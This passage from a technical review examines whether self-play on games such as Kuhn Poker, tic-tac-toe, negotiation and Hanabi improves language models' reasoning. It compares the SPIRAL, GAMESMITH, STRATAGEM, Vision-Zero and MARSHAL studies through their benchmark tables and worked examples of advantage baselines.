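When Liu and colleagues trained a model without the role baselines, which reduce this noise, it gradually stopped reasoning before its moves. According to the online overview of their work, the written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost none. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The size of the updates varied erratically and then fell almost to zero, which means that the model had more or less stopped learning. With the role baselines, the updates stayed at a steady size and the model kept reasoning before its moves.

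Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse. They give its starting point as 200 steps in the introduction and 100 in the main text, while an appendix puts the fall in mathematics at around step 150. These figures may describe different stages of one decline, since the reasoning could start to shorten well before it disappears.

It is less clear why noisy updates should remove the reasoning in particular. The reason may be that the reward depends only on who wins, so it doesn't directly encourage reasoning before a move. If a few unlucky batches make short replies more likely, both players reason less, since they are copies of the same model, and the model still wins as often as it loses. Against a strong outside opponent, it would lose more often, and the reward would discourage the change.

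Liu and colleagues conclude that mathematics scores fell sharply because the model stopped reasoning, since both happened at the same time. They are probably right, because competition problems are hard to solve without any working. But the model's updates were also erratic in that run, which could have done other damage. Either way, the choice of baseline changed the mathematics score by more than 20 points in this experiment. If another group found that self-play made a model worse at mathematics, the cause could be how the group computed the advantage rather than the game itself.

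### A decision in Kuhn Poker

Kuhn Poker is small enough to analyse by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check, which means betting nothing, or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second can also check, and the higher card wins the pot. If the second player bets instead, the first must fold or call.

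Liu and colleagues quote a reply in which the model holds the Jack and faces a bet. The Jack is the lowest card, so a call always loses. The model works out the expected value of each choice, meaning its average result in chips:

$$EV(\text{call}) = 0 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = -2, \qquad EV(\text{fold}) = -1.$$

Folding loses less, so the model folds.

The Queen is harder, because the right choice depends on how the opponent plays. Suppose the opponent always bets with the King and also bets with the Jack a fraction $q$ of the time, as a bluff. The opponent was equally likely to get either card, so after a bet the chance of a Jack is $q/(1+q)$. Calling is worth

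$$EV(\text{call}) = 2 \cdot \frac{q}{1+q} - 2 \cdot \frac{1}{1+q} = \frac{2(q-1)}{1+q}.$$

Calling is better than folding, which always loses one chip, when $q$ is above one third. On average, calling loses two thirds of a chip against someone who bluffs with half of their Jacks, and two chips against someone who never bluffs.

If the model always folds its Queens during self-play, bluffing with the Jack becomes profitable, and the updates make bluffs more common. Once bluffs are common enough, calling becomes the better choice. The model therefore has to keep re-estimating how likely a bet is to be a bluff. Liu and colleagues believe that calculations like these are among the reasoning patterns that carry over to mathematics.

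### Gains on the reasoning tests

The training is short, at 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples in all. Each sample is one turn, so the model plays considerably fewer than 51,200 games. A run with Qwen3-4B-Base took about 25 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Liu and colleagues say gains began to level off in longer runs, so more of the same training may not add much.

They trained five models on all three games and tested each on the eight benchmarks from the start of the report.

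| Starting model | Kind of model | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B | Llama model with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from a strong reasoning model | +1.4 |

Doubling the size of the Qwen model made almost no difference to the gain, but the kind of model seems to matter much more. The first three models, which had been trained neither to answer requests nor to imitate a reasoning model, gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the last two gained 2 at most. Octothinker is stronger evidence for this pattern than the earlier comparison of Qwen with Llama, because it comes from the Llama family and still gained four times as much as the instruction-tuned Llama. However, Octothinker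 also had extra training, which may explain part of the difference.

The pattern fits the view that games mostly draw out abilities that other kinds of further training would also draw out. The DeepSeek model had less room to improve, but in the 2025 version of the study it still averaged only 59.7% before training on the games. It gained 2.0 points in that version, and more than half of that gain came from one 30-problem AIME test.

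In their online overview, Liu and colleagues come close to the elicitation view. They write about reinforcing reasoning patterns that pretrained models already have, and about abilities that are latent before the games begin. They differ from a sceptic mainly because they expect competition to select the patterns that work across many situations.

The last two rows of the table matter most for concerns about spillovers because they cover models that had already been through further training, which are the kind people mostly use. Training on games improved these models only a little.

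### Playing or copying a better player

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could get the same benefit by reading good games. They had Qwen3-32B play against itself, collected 25,000 records of winning play, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model one-eighth the size, to imitate them.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitation of 25,000 expert games | 39.7 |
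| Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

Imitation produced a little over half of the full gain, so a good part of the improvement doesn't require the model to play and could come from reading orderly reasoning that ends with a clearly marked answer. Self-play on Kuhn Poker still scored 3.7 points higher than imitation, without help from a larger model. Huan and colleagues found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning over imitation on mathematics problems, so the advantage may come more from the training method than from games.

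Kuhn Poker, a three-card game, produced a gain of 9.4 points by itself, and adding the other two games raised the result by only 1.1 points. That difference may be real, since the three-game run varied by about half a point between random seeds.

### Training on the negotiation game alone

Simple Negotiation is the SPIRAL game that looks most like cooperation, although its zero-sum reward makes it a doubtful case of bargaining. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each game separately and reported the results in an appendix to the June 2025 version of their paper. These scores are a little lower than the later ones, partly because the researchers changed how they ran the tests, so they are best compared only with one another.

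| Games in training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.6 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Kuhn Poker | 76.4 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 37.0 | 56.5 | 41.4 |
| Negotiation | 76.4 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 54.2 | 40.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | 76.2 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 57.2 | 42.7 |
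| All three | 74.2 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 57.7 | 42.3 |

Training on the negotiation game raised the average by 6.9 points, somewhat less than training on the other games did, mainly because of a weaker result on the Minerva mathematics test. The negotiation model did best, however, on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. The online overview by Liu and colleagues reports a gain of 4.8 on mathematics for this model, but the six mathematics scores in the appendix work out to a gain of 7.4. It isn't clear why the two figures differ.

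The negotiation model didn't stand out much on these tests, as it probably would have if practice at making offers especially helped with algebra. Training on each of the three games raised the MATH500 score to about 76%, and so did training to imitate the larger model's games. Games as different as tic-tac-toe and trading are unlikely to teach the same mathematics, so much of the gain on that test probably comes from something all these forms of training share.

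The models differed more when they played games. Liu and colleagues had the three specialists compete against one another, and each won most often at the game it had trained on: 57.5% of games for tic-tac-toe, 64.2% for Kuhn Poker and 62.7% for negotiation. In games that none of the models had seen, the tic-tac-toe specialist did best at Snake, which involves moving around a grid (56.0%), and the negotiation specialist did best at Truth and Deception, a game of persuasion (55.8%).

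The most extreme result came from Pig Dice, in which a player can keep rolling to collect points but loses the turn's points on rolling a 1. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the poker specialist's success to its practice with probability, but the tic-tac-toe specialist, which had no such practice, won 56.7%. The negotiation specialist's score looks more like the result of a single bad habit, such as never stopping or making moves that the program rejects, than of weak probability skills. If so, much of the poker specialist's score came from games against an opponent that could hardly win.

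Adding negotiation to the other two training games lowered the benchmark average from 42.7 to 42.3, a gap that one more correct answer on one AIME exam would have closed.

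## Do more games help, and are games better than ordinary reasoning problems?

SPIRAL's models trained on at most three games, which is too few to show whether variety helps. Li and colleagues had a language model write 29 families of new games. They compared training on these with training on SPIRAL's three games and on ordinary reasoning problems, using the same number of tokens for each.

### Writing and checking new games

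Every GAMESMITH game fits one of three templates, each derived from a SPIRAL game: placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, or trading resources. The template's fixed code assigns rewards and controls what each player can see, and GPT-5 writes only the missing functions. For a betting game, this is mainly the function that ranks hands. In one new game, the best hand is the one whose total is closest to a target without going over, and in another it is the one with the largest gap between its highest and lowest cards.

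GPT-5 writes the rules in ordinary language and then turns them into code. Li and colleagues check the code partly by replay, which means running two copies of a game from the same random starting point with the same moves. For example, if they swap the opponent's hidden cards in one copy, the first player should see no difference until the cards are revealed. They also have a second model, Qwen3-32B, code the game from the rules without seeing GPT-5's code. The two versions must agree on the outcome in 60 replays.

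The second version matters because a game can run smoothly and still reward the wrong player. Li and colleagues tested their checks by planting 30 faults in SPIRAL's three games. The checks caught all 30, but only the comparison with an independent version caught the faults that swapped winner and loser. The researchers also checked ten of the accepted games by hand against their written rules. Eight matched exactly. The more serious of the two discrepancies, a rounding rule, changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

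The collection contains 26 of the 80 games GPT-5 proposed, plus SPIRAL's three games. Each game has variants with different notation, rules or sizes. Of the 336 variants, 173 change only the notation.

Four of the new games involve trading. The prompt given to GPT-5 required some trades to benefit both sides, since otherwise sensible players would never trade and every game would be a draw. But the reward is zero-sum, as in SPIRAL's trading game, and goes to the player whose holdings grow more in value. The additional trading games therefore add variety but no reward for joint gains.

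### Imitation, then self-play with CRAB

GAMESMITH's training has two stages. In the first, distillation, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself and a smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself for 200 steps.

SPIRAL's way of computing the advantage works poorly with hundreds of variants, because it keeps a separate running average for each variant and seat, and the model plays each one only a few times. With SPIRAL's decay of 0.95, an average that starts at 0 and should be 0.40 reaches only about 0.09 after five games. Li and colleagues replaced this method with CRAB, a baseline that also uses results from other games.

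CRAB combines two estimates of how well the model should do in a given game from a given seat. One is the average of the other results for that game and seat in the current batch. The other is a prediction from a simple linear model, fitted to earlier batches, which adds up the effects of the game's rules, its size and the seat. The baseline is their weighted average,

$$b = \frac{n\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{n + \kappa},$$

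where $\bar y$ is the average of the $n$ other results, $m$ is the prediction, and $\kappa$ is the number of results that the prediction counts for. Li and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 4 and play each sampled variant five times. With four other results, the two estimates have equal weight.

Suppose the model wins, and in the other four games from the same seat it won three and lost one. Their average is 0.5. If the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is

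$$b = \frac{4 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.1}{8} = 0.3,$$

so the advantage for the win is 0.7.

Li and colleagues then adjust this for each move by subtracting half of an estimate of how good the player's position was, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the position was already good, say 0.4, the advantage falls to 0.5. If the position was −0.4, the advantage rises to 0.9. Unlike in SPIRAL, a move made from a losing position therefore gets more credit for the eventual win.

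To test whether combining the estimates helped, Li and colleagues froze a model at step 120 and measured how far each baseline was from the true average result. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the batch average alone, 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.096 for CRAB, which combines the two. CRAB also gave better benchmark scores than SPIRAL's baseline on all four models they trained. On Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play raised the score from 62.5 to 62.7 with SPIRAL's baseline and to 64.9 with CRAB.

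### The comparison at equal budgets

These scores are averages over 13 benchmarks. Five test mathematics, six are BIG-Bench Hard tasks that involve logical deduction or tracking shapes, objects and positions, and the other two are MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
| Imitation of game moves without the reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
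| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| Imitation on non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation on the GAMESMITH games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 47.9 |
| The same, then self-play with CRAB | 64.9 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points from imitating a model eight times its size and another 2.4 from self-play. The 2.4 may be an overestimate, because Li and colleagues tested several checkpoints of each self-play run and report a selected one, while the distilled models' scores come from their final weights. Two self-play runs that differed only slightly in how they set $\kappa$ were as much as 1.7 points apart at the same step. CRAB's lead over SPIRAL's baseline is more convincing than any single score, because it appeared on all four models and again when Li and colleagues repeated the runs with one play per variant. The gains of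 0.3 points on GLM and 0.9 on Mistral-Nemo are too small to show that self-play added anything for those two models.

Copying a teacher's good moves isn't enough for a model to benefit from imitation. When Li and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning from the training data and kept only its moves, every model scored far below its untrained level. Qwen3-4B-Base began almost every reply with a final answer, without working anything out. This is a harsh test, since the training taught the models to skip reasoning altogether.

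The non-game comparison used only the same teacher's solutions with correct answers to logic puzzles, spatial problems and mathematics problems. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPIRAL's three games did about as well as these problems, and the new games did 1.7 points better. The new games were also ahead by 3.1 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.3 on GLM, but they were 5.8 points behind on Mistral-Nemo. Their average advantage across the four models is about 0.6 points, but this depends heavily on which models are included.

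Mistral-Nemo is the largest of the four, with about twelve billion parameters, but it had the lowest score before training. It learned a lot from the teacher's solutions to ordinary problems, so the teacher wasn't too different for it to imitate. The same teacher's games helped it less, and SPIRAL's three games slightly lowered its average. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 32.2% to 20.1% after training on the GAMESMITH games. Mistral-Nemo is instruction-tuned, but that alone can't explain its weaker results with games, because Li and colleagues also count GLM as instruction-tuned, and GLM did well with games.

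The mathematics scores are more surprising. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7% on the mathematics tests after training on games and 40.6% after training on the non-game set, even though about 43% of the non-game examples were mathematics problems. Li and colleagues say the games contain no mathematics, but they also attribute the new games' advantage over SPIRAL's in mathematics to arithmetic, since players have to add up cards, take remainders and value sets of goods. Practising arithmetic isn't the same as solving competition problems, but it does give the games more in common with the tests.

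The game examples may also have been longer. Li and colleagues list 40,042 non-game solutions and 8,208 game records, with the same total number of tokens in each set. If both figures describe the final training sets, the game records were almost five times as long on average. Both models trained for the same number of steps, with 32 examples per step, so the model trained on games would also have processed almost five times as much text, by going over its examples more often. Longer reasoning and more repetition could explain some of its lead.

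Games helped most on the tasks that resemble them. After distillation on the new games, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 28.5 points on logical deduction, 18.9 on spatial tasks and tracking, 13.2 on mathematics and 6.7 on knowledge. The first two groups make up six of the 13 benchmarks, so they count for a lot in the overall average. SPIRAL's average gives more weight to mathematics, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

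### How much variety adds

All four models scored 1.9 to 5.2 points higher with the GAMESMITH games than with SPIRAL's three games at the same budget. Li and colleagues tested variety more directly by keeping the number of game records fixed and changing the number of game families. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 with four families and 63.5 with 23, and the largest increase came between four and eight.

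Training on more families of games helps, but most of the gain came from the first four. They put the model 13.6 points above its untrained score, and nineteen more added 4.4. In the main comparison, the model trained on all 29 families scored 62.5, so there is no sign that the last six added anything, although the two experiments may not have used the same number of records.

Training on more records from all 29 game families raised the average score from 57.0 to 62.3, but the gains stopped at about 1,000 records. Generating millions of games would therefore probably not improve this kind of distillation much.

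Variety may matter more in self-play, where a model can run out of things to learn from a small game. On SPIRAL's three games, the four models drew between 7% and 13% of their games at the start of self-play and between 25% and 31% by the end. Once most games of tic-tac-toe end in a draw, a model can learn little from the result. On the larger collection of games, at most about 15% were draws at the end.

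The broader training also produced better players. Li and colleagues tested the two trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base against an instruction-tuned model of the same size, on game variants that neither version had seen. The version trained on GAMESMITH won 42.5% of its best-of-three series, and the one trained on SPIRAL's games won 33.5%. The gap had been larger before self-play, when the distilled versions won 39.7% and 26.7%. On trading games, the GAMESMITH version led by 43.6% to 32.7% before self-play, but afterwards the two were about level, at 48.7% and 51.0%, so the wider range of trading games didn't produce a better trader in the end.

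### Games against labelled problems in reinforcement learning

Distillation produced most of these gains, so the results are weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning works better on games than on ordinary problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a closer comparison in *Vision-Zero*. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on a version of "Who Is the Spy?", a social-deduction game in which players try to work out who is hiding something.

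Four civilians see an image and the spy sees a blank one. Over two rounds, each player gives a spoken-style clue about the image, and later players can read the earlier clues. The spy has to guess what the others see and sound convincing. The civilians have to show they can see the image without revealing so much that the spy can bluff. Then the civilians vote on who the spy is.

Unlike SPIRAL's games, this one has teammates. The spy's reward for the clues is the opposite of the civilians' combined reward, but each civilian also loses a little for drawing more votes than the other civilians. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for a fellow civilian, the civilians receive an average of 0.25 votes each. The spy receives 2.75 more votes than that average and, at the study's setting of 0.1 per vote, gets a reward of −0.275. Each of the three unaccused civilians gets about 0.094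 and the accused one about −0.006, for a total of 0.275. A civilian therefore gains when the team exposes the spy, but also gains by looking less suspicious than a teammate.

The vote has its own reward, which a program can check. A correct vote earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and admitting uncertainty earns −0.5. Training switches to giving clues when the civilians find the spy too easily, and to voting when they struggle.

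Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on computer-generated scenes, charts and ordinary photographs. Its average score on six tests of mathematical and logical reasoning with images rose from 41.1 to between 44.3 and 44.5, depending on the training images. The best of four models trained on labelled problems averaged 42.3, but those models had different training recipes, so the comparison is imperfect. Two averages in the published table don't match the scores beside them, so the averages here are calculated from the individual scores.

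For two other models, Wang and colleagues ran the labelled-problem training themselves under the same settings, using a set of problems called MM-Eureka.

| Model | Untrained | Labelled problems | Vision-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8 | 45.4 | 47.4 |

The game helped more than the labelled problems did for both models, by 1.3 and 2.0 points, and one of these models is larger than most in this literature. But the labelled problems hardly helped either model, so they were a weak baseline. It is also unclear how much self-play contributed. On LogicVista, one of the six tests, alternating between voting and clue practice beat voting alone by about one point and clue practice alone by about two. Voting, which is closer to an ordinary problem with a checkable answer, therefore did slightly better by itself than clue practice, the self-play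 part.

*GlyphBench* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on games, mathematics and code. It starts each run from the same version of Qwen3.5-4B and measures transfer on a separate set of reasoning tasks, which separates the subject of the training from the method more cleanly than GAMESMITH does. However, the mathematics run uses a fixed set of 100 difficult problems, and its training reward rose quickly and then levelled off. Better transfer from games than from a small set of problems that the model has largely learned wouldn't show that games are better than mathematics training in general.

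### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep SPIRAL's three games but change which reasoning gets rewarded. They give two reasons why ordinary self-play may transfer poorly.

The first reason, which Feng and colleagues call domain specificity, is that a win rewards all the reasoning behind it equally, whether or not that reasoning is useful elsewhere. A model may bet because a King usually wins, or because it has listed the possible cases and worked out the expected value of each. Only the second habit would help with a mathematics problem. The second reason, contextual stasis, is that a game's rules and setting stay the same from turn to turn, while each step in a mathematics problem can create a new sub-problem. A model can therefore do well in a simple game without learning to build on its earlier conclusions.

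STRATAGEM has GPT-4 read a sample of the finished games and give each two scores. The first, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning relies on abstract concepts, a clear structure and general principles. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on what came before. The new advantage is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \varphi\, A + 0.2\,\psi,$$

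where $A$ is SPIRAL's advantage. If a win has an advantage of 0.57, $\varphi$ is 0.85 and $\psi$ is 0.75, the new advantage is about 0.63. If both scores are 0, the win earns nothing.

Oddly, multiplying by the first score, $\varphi$, means that a loss with an advantage of −1.33 keeps its full penalty if the reasoning was perfectly abstract, but gets no penalty from the game if the reasoning was entirely game-specific. The model therefore learns more from abstract reasoning in both wins and losses, and such reasoning is encouraged only to the extent that it wins more often than expected. The second score rewards a way of reasoning whatever the result. This makes GPT-4's opinion part of the training signal, so STRATAGEM gives up one of SPIRAL's attractions, that the model learns only from the outcomes of games.

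Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and also reran SPIRAL with its published code.

| Benchmark | Untrained | SPIRAL, rerun | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Minerva | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
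| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

STRATAGEM's average is 5.8 points above the SPIRAL rerun's, but the rerun did much worse than the original. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 42.3 in the June 2025 version of the original study, using the same model, games and benchmarks, and starting from the same average before training on games. STRATAGEM's average is only 1.0 point higher than that. The doubled score on AIME 2024 means six problems solved instead of three.

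Feng and colleagues also tried five values for the weight on $\psi$, which is 0.2 in the formula, and scored each on the same benchmarks. The averages ranged from 38.9 to 43.3, and the headline result uses the highest. Choosing a setting by its test scores tends to make a method look better than it would on new tests. Without $\psi$, the average was 40.8.

The reweighting seems to change how the model reasons. Five raters who didn't know which model had written which text scored STRATAGEM's reasoning 4.06 out of 5 for abstraction, SPIRAL's 3.24 and the untrained model's 2.48. The training therefore produced the style it rewarded, but these ratings don't show that the style caused the better mathematics scores.

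STRATAGEM gives only weak support for using more games. Training on all three games gave an average of 43.3, compared with 42.0 for Kuhn Poker alone. Most of that difference comes from three competition problems, two on AIME and one on AMC.

### Coding

There is much less evidence that games improve coding than that they improve mathematics. SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, GAMESMITH's thirteen and Vision-Zero's six reasoning tests include no programming. Feng and colleagues did test coding, reporting pass@1 scores on HumanEval, in which the model writes a Python function from a short description.

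| Starting model | Training | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SPIRAL, three games | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | STRATAGEM, three games | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | STRATAGEM without $\psi$ | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | STRATAGEM, tic-tac-toe only | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | STRATAGEM, Kuhn Poker only | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | STRATAGEM, negotiation only | 78.2 |
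| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SPIRAL, three games | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | STRATAGEM, three games | 81.4 |

The base model gained about ten points whichever game it played and whether or not GPT-4 scored its reasoning. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to better logical structure, but tic-tac-toe and negotiation would probably have had more different effects if the model had benefited from particular reasoning skills learned in each game. A simpler possibility is that the model lost points before game training because of the format of its replies. The test prompts the model to write only the function, and a base model that keeps writing after the function ends can fail even when its code is right.

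An instruction-tuned model would be a better test of this explanation, because it already knows how to follow such a request. Feng and colleagues trained one, but they compare it only with SPIRAL and list no score for the model before training, so the results don't show whether games improved its coding.

In the earlier result from *lmgame-Bench*, by contrast, training on Tetris and Sokoban didn't improve scores on the BIRD coding test. That study used single-player games and a harder kind of task, so it doesn't directly contradict the HumanEval scores. But HumanEval tests only short, self-contained functions, so a gain there wouldn't show that a model had become better at finding bugs or working on a large program.

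## Do cooperative games improve reasoning as competitive games do?

SPIRAL, GAMESMITH and STRATAGEM all reward a model for beating an opponent. If the gains come from habits such as working through cases and weighing probabilities, cooperative games should produce gains too. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2025) trained copies of one model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of the cooperative game Hanabi, separately and together, then tested each copy by itself on ordinary benchmarks. Training on Hanabi helped more than training on poker and less than training on tic-tac-toe, but all the gains were small.

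### Reading a partner's clues in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a clue. A clue points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding returns a token, and the team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit its stack. The players share one score, the sum of the highest cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

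A clue identifies cards but not what to do with them, so the player who receives it has to work out why their partner gave it.

MARSHAL uses Mini Hanabi, which has two players with three cards each and a deck with three 1s and one 2 in each of two colors, red and yellow. Suppose nobody has played a card yet, and player A can see that B holds a yellow 1 and two red 1s. The five cards A can't see are a red 1, a red 2, two yellow 1s and a yellow 2. Each card in A's hand therefore has a 3/5 probability of being a 1, which is safe to play.

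B now points out A's only red card. Taken literally, this makes the card a worse bet, because it could equally well be the red 1 or the red 2, and the chance of a 1 drops to 1/2. But B can see the card and chose to mention it. If B always gives this clue for a red 1 and gives it a fraction $s$ of the time for a red 2, then

$$P(\text{red 1} \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

At $s = 1/4$ the chance is 80%, so A should play the card.

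The calculation is the same as in Kuhn Poker, where an opponent who bets has a King with probability $1/(1+q)$ if they bluff with a fraction $q$ of their Jacks. But a poker player gains by keeping the opponent uncertain, while both Hanabi players gain when $s$ is close to zero, because the clue is then reliable.

Self-play also works differently in cooperative games. In a zero-sum game the opponent gets harder to beat as the model improves, whereas in Hanabi the partner gets easier to work with and the two copies can raise their total reward directly. The copies may also settle on private conventions that no one else understands. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues note in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) that specialised Hanabi programs reached about 24 points in pairs of identical copies but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. When they mixed two different language models in one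 team, its score was between those of the two unmixed teams, which suggests that ordinary language models rely less on private conventions. But those models had not trained on Hanabi with their own copies, as MARSHAL's had, and Yuan and colleagues' Hanabi scores all come from copies playing together.

### Credit for each turn and each seat

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason, whereas the largest gains in SPIRAL came from base models. They trained three specialists on one game each and a generalist on all three, for 200 steps. All the training used self-play, which carried over to other games much better than practice against fixed expert opponents.

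The reward in tic-tac-toe depends on the result, and in Kuhn Poker it is counted in chips. In Mini Hanabi, both players get a point during the game each time either one plays a card successfully, up to four points. A reply in the wrong format ends the game and brings a penalty of 10. The training also includes a small incentive to keep replies short.

SPIRAL gives all of a player's turns in a game the same advantage. MARSHAL credits a turn only with the rewards that come from that turn onwards:

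$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j - \bar R_p.$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward on turn $j$, $K$ is the player's last turn, and $\bar R_p$ is the average of all such sums for seat $p$ in the batch. Suppose a player gets rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 over four turns. The sums from each turn onwards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. If the average is 1, the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the last turn gets no credit for points the team had already scored. But the average is the same for early and late turns, so a good move near the end can get a negative advantage because few points remain to be won.

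In tic-tac-toe, the result comes only at the end, so this rule differs from SPIRAL's mainly in how it handles the small rewards for format and brevity.

Each seat has its own average, as in SPIRAL. Separate averages matter less in Hanabi, because both players receive the same points. When Yuan and colleagues removed them, the Hanabi specialist's score on Mini Hanabi fell only from 55.6% to 52.5% of the maximum.

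The credit rule mattered far more. A model trained on the same three games with SPIRAL's way of computing the advantage scored 24.9% on Mini Hanabi, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model and 54.3% for the MARSHAL generalist. A poor result from cooperative training may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the game, as with the thinking collapse in SPIRAL.

### Testing each model by itself

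Yuan and colleagues used seven benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC 2023, AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra word problems), the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond. The last column of this table is calculated from the individual scores on all of these except AQUA-RAT.

| Training | Average of seven | AQUA-RAT alone | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 39.8 | 64.2 |
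| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 46.5 | 66.4 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 48.4 | 63.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 48.0 | 64.4 |
| All three | 62.79 | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| SPIRAL baseline | 63.75 | 51.2 | 65.8 |

Training on Hanabi raised the average by 1.3 points, compared with 2.8 for tic-tac-toe and 0.6 for Kuhn Poker. The SPIRAL baseline, which trained only on competitive games, gained more than the generalist that also played Hanabi. All of these gains are small, as were SPIRAL's gains in other models that had already had further training.

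Most of the improvement comes from AQUA-RAT, and it probably doesn't reflect better algebra. The same untrained model answered more than 80% of these problems correctly when Yuan and colleagues used it in systems of several cooperating or debating agents, which they tested with different software. Discussion between agents might explain some of that difference, but it could hardly double the score. It seems more likely that the single-model test missed many correct answers, either because the marking program couldn't find them or because the replies exceeded the 8,192-token limit. Game training that rewards correct formatting and shorter replies would help with both problems.

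With AQUA-RAT excluded, Hanabi training adds 0.2 points and Kuhn Poker training subtracts 0.7. Tic-tac-toe training still adds 2.2, mostly because the model solved four more competition problems, a difference that could easily be luck. On this evidence, cooperative and competitive games both have little effect on a model working alone.

### Putting several copies to work on one problem

Yuan and colleagues focused more on multi-agent systems, in which several agents, each run by a language model, work on a problem together. They used two such systems. In MAD (multi-agent debate), one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. In AutoGen, an assistant proposes a solution and another agent, standing in for the user, replies until the conversation ends. They describe MAD as competitive and AutoGen as cooperative. These labels describe the agents' roles, since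 both systems are scored only on whether the final answer is right.

| Training | Average in MAD | Average in AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 75.96 | 82.15 |
| SPIRAL baseline | 73.41 | 80.05 |

The generalist did best in both systems, gaining 3.5 points in MAD and 3.0 in AutoGen. Among the specialists, the tic-tac-toe model did best in MAD, and the Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi models tied for best in AutoGen.

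Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive practice prepares a model for debate and cooperative practice prepares it for collaboration. The debate scores fit this conclusion, since the Hanabi specialist improved least. The AutoGen scores fit it less well, because the poker specialist did just as well as the Hanabi specialist without ever having played a cooperative game. Poker and Hanabi both involve hidden cards, unlike tic-tac-toe, so practice at inferring what a partner or rival knows might help in AutoGen.

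The Hanabi specialist's 2.4-point gain in AutoGen is also narrow. The specialist solved three more AIME problems and three more AMC problems than the untrained model, but its scores on the other five benchmarks fell slightly overall. Its GPQA-Diamond score dropped from 47.5% to 45.0%.

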